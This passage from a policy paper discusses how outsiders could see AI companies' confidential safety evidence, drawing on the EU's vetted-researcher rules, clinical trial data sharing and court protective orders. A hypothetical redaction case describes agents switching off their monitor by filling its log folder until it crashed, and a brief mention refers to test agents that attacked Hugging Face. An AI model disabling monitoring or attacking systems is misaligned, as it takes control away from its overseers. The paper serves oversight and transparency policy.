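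The study supports part of the paper's argument. Anthropic would not have posted forecasts for an unreleased model on its website, but it let METR read them, and the public learned something important as a result. If publication had been the only option, Anthropic might have kept everything to itself. A law requiring publication could have made some of the evidence public, but companies would probably still have been able to redact trade secrets, as they can in California.

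But financial auditing is a poor precedent for publishing a verdict in place of the evidence. A listed company publishes its accounts, and the auditor says whether they fairly represent its finances. Investors can disagree with the auditor, compare the figures with a competitor's, or spot anything odd. They would learn far less from an auditor who announced that profits had roughly doubled but could not say how she knew. Accountants also have detailed standards for what counts as profit, while there is no agreed way to measure AI's contribution to research. That makes it more important for other scientists to see the evidence, as Cotra argues.

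AI companies could follow the accounting model more closely. Anthropic could publish its own central estimate of the acceleration, the range it considers plausible and how it defines each figure. METR could then read the private records and say whether they support what Anthropic published. Readers could compare these specific figures with those in the next report, and a company that rounded a figure in its own favour would know that someone with access to its files would check it.

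## Access for selected outsiders without publication

Anthropic chose METR, set the terms and could have ended the arrangement. Outsiders can also see confidential company records under European law, in medical research and in the courts, but in those cases someone other than the company can decide at least part of the arrangement.

| | EU vetted researchers | Clinical trial platforms | Protective orders in US lawsuits |
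|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in? | Researchers at universities and similar bodies, with no relevant commercial interest | Researchers with a sound scientific plan | The other side's lawyers and approved experts |
| Who decides? | A national regulator | An independent panel, or sometimes the company | A judge |
| What can they see? | Data needed to study "systemic risks" in the EU | Anonymised records of individual patients | Documents relevant to the dispute |
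| What may they say afterwards? | They must publish their results free of charge | They publish results but not patient records | Nothing outside the case, unless the judge allows it |
| What if someone breaks the rules? | A researcher can lose access; a company can be fined | A researcher can lose access and be sued | The judge can impose penalties, including for contempt |

### Europe's vetted researchers

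Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask a company directly for data that is already public, such as posts. To see non-public data, they need approval from the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, whose *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven criteria, including data security and independence from commercial interests.

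The procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025):

1. The regulator normally has 80 working days to decide on an application. If it approves, it tells the company what to provide, by when and under what conditions.
2. The company can object that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. The regulator rules on the objection.
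3. If the company still disagrees, it can request mediation at its own expense, which can add up to 65 working days. If mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands unless a court overturns it.

Commercial concerns can justify changing how researchers see the data, for example by making them work inside a secure computer system, but they do not automatically justify refusing access. The company also cannot add its own data storage rules if they would hinder the research. It therefore has much less control than Anthropic had over METR.

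So far the scheme has produced very little. It opened in October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In September Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, told a conference that regulators had not yet approved any applications (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). Earlier that month, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries, but AlgorithmWatch's own account, from the scheme's first week, describes only a request.

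In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe being refused TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened and received the refusal almost four months later, having failed five of the seven criteria. They could not prove that they worked at universities because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal filing and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start, but a small watchdog group has no such staff.

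The Commission has been tougher about access to public data. On 5 December 2025 it fined the platform X €120 million for three breaches of the Act (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). According to Eunews, €40 million of that was for obstructing access to public data. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that X had used restrictive eligibility rules, delayed reviews and blocked scraping (the automated copying of web pages).

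X has challenged the decision in court, arguing in part that the Commission interpreted Article 40 too broadly, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-120/26* (2026). MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reports that in July the Commission accepted X's plan to comply within six months, even though a board of national regulators had found the plan inadequate overall. The investigation began in 2023, so researchers will have waited about three years for a remedy.

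From January 2027, researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI because the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and that it is unclear how far the duties extend to ordinary chats. A researcher might learn how ChatGPT selects its sources. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test, so Article 40 would probably not have given researchers access to the agents' records.

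### Clinical trial data

The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project, which began in 2011, has decided since 2014 who may use Johnson & Johnson's trial data. Researchers submit a plan, and those YODA approves analyse patients' records inside a secure system and take out only the results. Vivli, a non-profit platform that opened in 2018, holds data from many companies and universities, which can review requests themselves or leave the decision to an independent panel.

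For its first project, YODA received all of Medtronic's patient data on Infuse, a product that helps bones fuse after spinal surgery. Two university teams analysed the data separately and reported in 2013 that Infuse had no meaningful advantage for patients over a bone graft. One team also found that earlier papers had under-reported Infuse's harms. Doctors could read both analyses without seeing anyone's medical records.

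Few researchers used these platforms at first. Ann Marie Navar and colleagues found that three of them, including YODA, offered data from 3,255 trials by the end of 2015, but that researchers had requested data from only about 15% of those trials. Researchers had published almost no papers using the data by then, but they have published many more since.

Access can also be too awkward to use well. In 2015 Joanna Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 adolescents. GlaxoSmithKline let them read the patients' case forms only through a remote computer screen. Checking a third of the forms took them about 1,000 hours. They still found that the drug had not worked and had caused more harm than the original paper suggested.

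Medical researchers usually know that a trial took place, because companies have to register most trials. Outsiders often do not know which tests an AI company has run, so they cannot request the results. Article 40 is meant to solve a similar problem by requiring platforms to publish catalogues of their data, though Weller called the catalogues "highly superficial so far". An AI company could publish a list of its safety tests and incident logs, with dates, without revealing their contents.

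### Secrets in court

American courts routinely handle trade secrets under protective orders, which limit who sees a company's documents and what they may do with them. A judge can issue one if the company shows good cause. The strictest orders let lawyers and outside experts read material that their clients may not see. In disputes over software, experts often have to inspect the code on a computer with no internet connection. If the parties disagree about whether a document should be protected, the company usually has to justify keeping it secret, and the judge can read it in private before ruling.

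Courts have already used these methods with AI companies. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI let the newspaper's experts search its training data on computers it controlled. In November 2024 OpenAI engineers accidentally erased some of the experts' work, which OpenAI blamed on a change the newspaper had requested. Whoever was at fault, outside evaluators should be able to keep a copy of their notes somewhere other than the company's machines.

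Protective orders can also hide dangers. In 2006 David Egilman, an expert witness in lawsuits over the antipsychotic drug Zyprexa, helped a *New York Times* reporter get sealed documents. The newspaper reported that Eli Lilly, which made Zyprexa, had played down the drug's links to weight gain and high blood sugar. Egilman later paid Lilly $100,000 to settle its claim against him, and in 2008 the judge unsealed many documents. Companies will not trust a confidentiality rule unless breaking it carries a penalty, but Egilman had no quick way to get a ruling that patients needed the information.

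### Graded access and safe harbours for AI

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access for people who test models:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers ("black-box") | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
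| AL2 | See some internal workings, such as how likely the model thought each possible next word was ("grey-box") | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | See all the internal workings and retrain the model ("white-box") | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

The paper also counts time as a form of access. Two outside evaluators, Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Deeper access makes an evaluator less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it can reveal a model's design, and an evaluator who works with several companies may carry one company's ideas to another. The paper suggests safeguards such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and logs of every file opened.

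These levels would help readers judge a test, since a finding of no dangerous ability is much weaker evidence at AL1 than at AL3. But the levels describe only what an evaluator can see. A company could grant AL3 access to a friendly evaluator and then forbid her to publish anything.

In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) focused on who chooses the evaluators. They studied six AI developers and found that the companies controlled access, so they could favour research that matched their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. Researchers who probed a model could lose their accounts and often had no adequate way to appeal. Seven of the report's eight recommendations were for companies, including cheaper access and stable versions of models that others could retest. The eighth was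 for policymakers to create an access scheme run by an independent intermediary.

In 2024, no company in the report was sharing studies of how people use its models, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since published some. The EU's decision on ChatGPT will provide an independent intermediary, but only for the risks the Digital Services Act covers.

Harrington and Vermeulen also asked for better "safe harbours", which are promises not to punish researchers who test a system in good faith. Without such promises, researchers risk being sued. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had collected posts from the platform for its research. A judge dismissed the case the next year, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, but a smaller group might have given up before then. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring computer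 crime charges over good-faith security research. This policy does not stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it may not cover someone who tests a chatbot for dangerous medical advice.

Legislators could create a safe harbour for any researcher who avoids other people's private data, causes no damage and gives the company time to repair serious flaws. Nobody would have to select the researchers, so it would protect someone like Keiji Hayashi as well as a professor. But it would only help with models that outsiders can already use, and it would give them no access to a company's files.

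### How an adjudicator could rule on a redaction

An evaluator who thinks a company has redacted too much can usually only object. An independent adjudicator could settle the dispute. The United States has a similar body for government secrets, the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which hears appeals when an agency refuses to declassify a document. The panel has released at least some additional text from most of the documents it has ruled on. People probably appeal the most doubtful redactions, so this doesn't show that most government secrecy is unjustified. But the panel's members come from agencies that keep secrets themselves, and even they have often found that an agency withheld too much.

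For AI, a government could appoint a small panel with technical, legal and security expertise, and pay for it with a levy on all large developers so that no company could dismiss it. The EU's rules for experts who advise on vetted access would be a good model, since they require experts to sign a declaration that they have no financial or personal ties to either side. The panel should also hear from an advocate for disclosure who has read the disputed passage, because an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may not argue hard enough for disclosure.

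Suppose a company removes this paragraph from its public risk report:

> We added a reward for finishing long tasks without asking for approval, at one-fifth the weight of the main reward. The share of runs in which an agent switched off our monitor then rose from 0.2% to 1.4%. The agents filled the log folder until the monitor crashed. We have not fixed the fault. We expect the share to exceed 3% in our next model.

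On 1 February 2027 the company files its claim, arguing that the reward is a trade secret, that the crash method would help attackers, and that the forecast reveals the company's plans. The adjudicator publishes a notice giving the paragraph's topic and length and the company's grounds, but not the text itself. The advocate then reads the paragraph and argues for publishing everything except the crash method. The company's engineers have to explain what a rival or an attacker would gain from each part.

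The adjudicator rules on 1 March:

- **The percentages and the forecast:** Publish. A rival could not build anything with them, and everyone already assumes that the company is working on another model. People at risk need to know that the problem is growing.
- **The reward:** Publish that it exists, because it may have caused the danger and other companies could avoid the same mistake. The exact weight would save a rival some experiments and tells the public little, so the company may withhold it until 1 March 2029.
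- **The crash method:** Withhold it until the company repairs the fault, and then publish a general description. If there is no repair by 30 May 2027, the company must say so publicly, and the adjudicator will review the decision.

The public version then reads:

> We added a reward for finishing long tasks without asking for approval [weight withheld until 1 March 2029]. The share of runs in which an agent switched off our monitor then rose from 0.2% to 1.4%. [Method withheld until repair; review on 30 May 2027.] We have not repaired the fault. We expect the share to exceed 3% in our next model.

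The adjudicator publishes its reasons as well, so other companies know they can't hide similar percentages. The company has ten working days to appeal to a judge, and the whole paragraph stays secret in the meantime. A long report might contain hundreds of redactions. To keep the work manageable, the adjudicator could rule only on disputed redactions and a random sample of the rest, and charge the company for each claim it loses.

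Access arrangements like these would not work for long if the company could withdraw whenever a decision went against it. A contract could hold one company to the arrangement for a few years, but binding every developer would require a law.

### Three difficult applicants

A journalist who asks to see an AI company's incident log but refuses to sign a confidentiality agreement would get no access under any of the three existing designs. The US Supreme Court held in *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984) that a court can bar even a newspaper that is a party to a lawsuit from publishing what it learns from the other side's confidential documents. The journalist's refusal is reasonable, since her job is to publish, and Tom Jefferson refused Roche's terms for similar reasons. The company could also reasonably refuse to show her a flaw it has not repaired. But American journalists can ask a judge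 to unseal court records without promising anything, and she should likewise be able to challenge any redaction before the adjudicator. If material is safe to read but not to copy in bulk, she could read it in something like the chemical reading rooms without promising silence.

An advocacy group that receives money from a rival AI company is harder to accommodate because its staff might pass on what they read, even unintentionally. Article 40 would probably exclude the group for lack of independence, and Harrington and Vermeulen warn that the article's definition of a research organisation may also exclude groups simply because they do advocacy. American courts use a more precise test, based on whether a particular person takes part in a competitor's business decisions. Under that test, the group could nominate an outside expert with no ties to its funder, who would read the files and report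 her conclusions.

The adjudicator should also require evidence that a rival funds a critic, because otherwise a company could exclude the critic by making an accusation. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project, partly to ask about links to OpenAI's rival Elon Musk, and the group's founder said there were none. Even a group that does take a rival's money should be free to challenge a redaction, because its argument may still be right.

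The last applicant is a university group in Kenya that wants to know whether a model could help criminals attack African banks. Its government has little influence over the company. Article 40 is open to researchers based outside the EU, but they must study risks within the EU, so the group would have to ask about EU banks instead. It would also have to meet demanding security standards, which may cost more than the research.

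An AI access scheme should therefore cover risks anywhere in the world, pay for secure access where applicants cannot afford it, and reserve some places for countries without a large AI industry. Even then, the Kenyan group might lose to better-known applicants, so publication is the only form of access it could count on.

### Does selection create insiders?

People who gain access to a company's secrets also gain status and the chance to do work that others can't, and they may come to value the company's trust more than the public's. They may also have to stay quiet about what they know best. METR, for example, tells staff in its confidentiality policy not to use non-public information when commenting on AI companies, except in official communications. Journalists and legislators then have to rely on a few experts who can't fully explain their views, while experts without access are easier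 to ignore.

Supporters of selective access usually reply that companies would disclose less if publication were the only option. Anthropic, for example, showed some forecasts only to METR. Under protective orders, companies in lawsuits likewise hand over documents that they would otherwise fight for months to withhold.

Restricted access is a good alternative to publication for training methods, unrepaired flaws and raw logs. It fails when a company uses it as an excuse to withhold facts that it could safely publish, such as an incident count it has already shown to METR.

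Selection does less damage if the company does not control it. Evaluators could serve fixed terms, with at least two teams reading the same files so that each can catch the other's mistakes. Once the adjudicator's release dates pass, everyone else could also check the evaluators' judgement. If the Kenyan group reads the evidence in 2029 and finds that the evaluators were too generous in 2027, the next evaluators will have a reason to be more careful.
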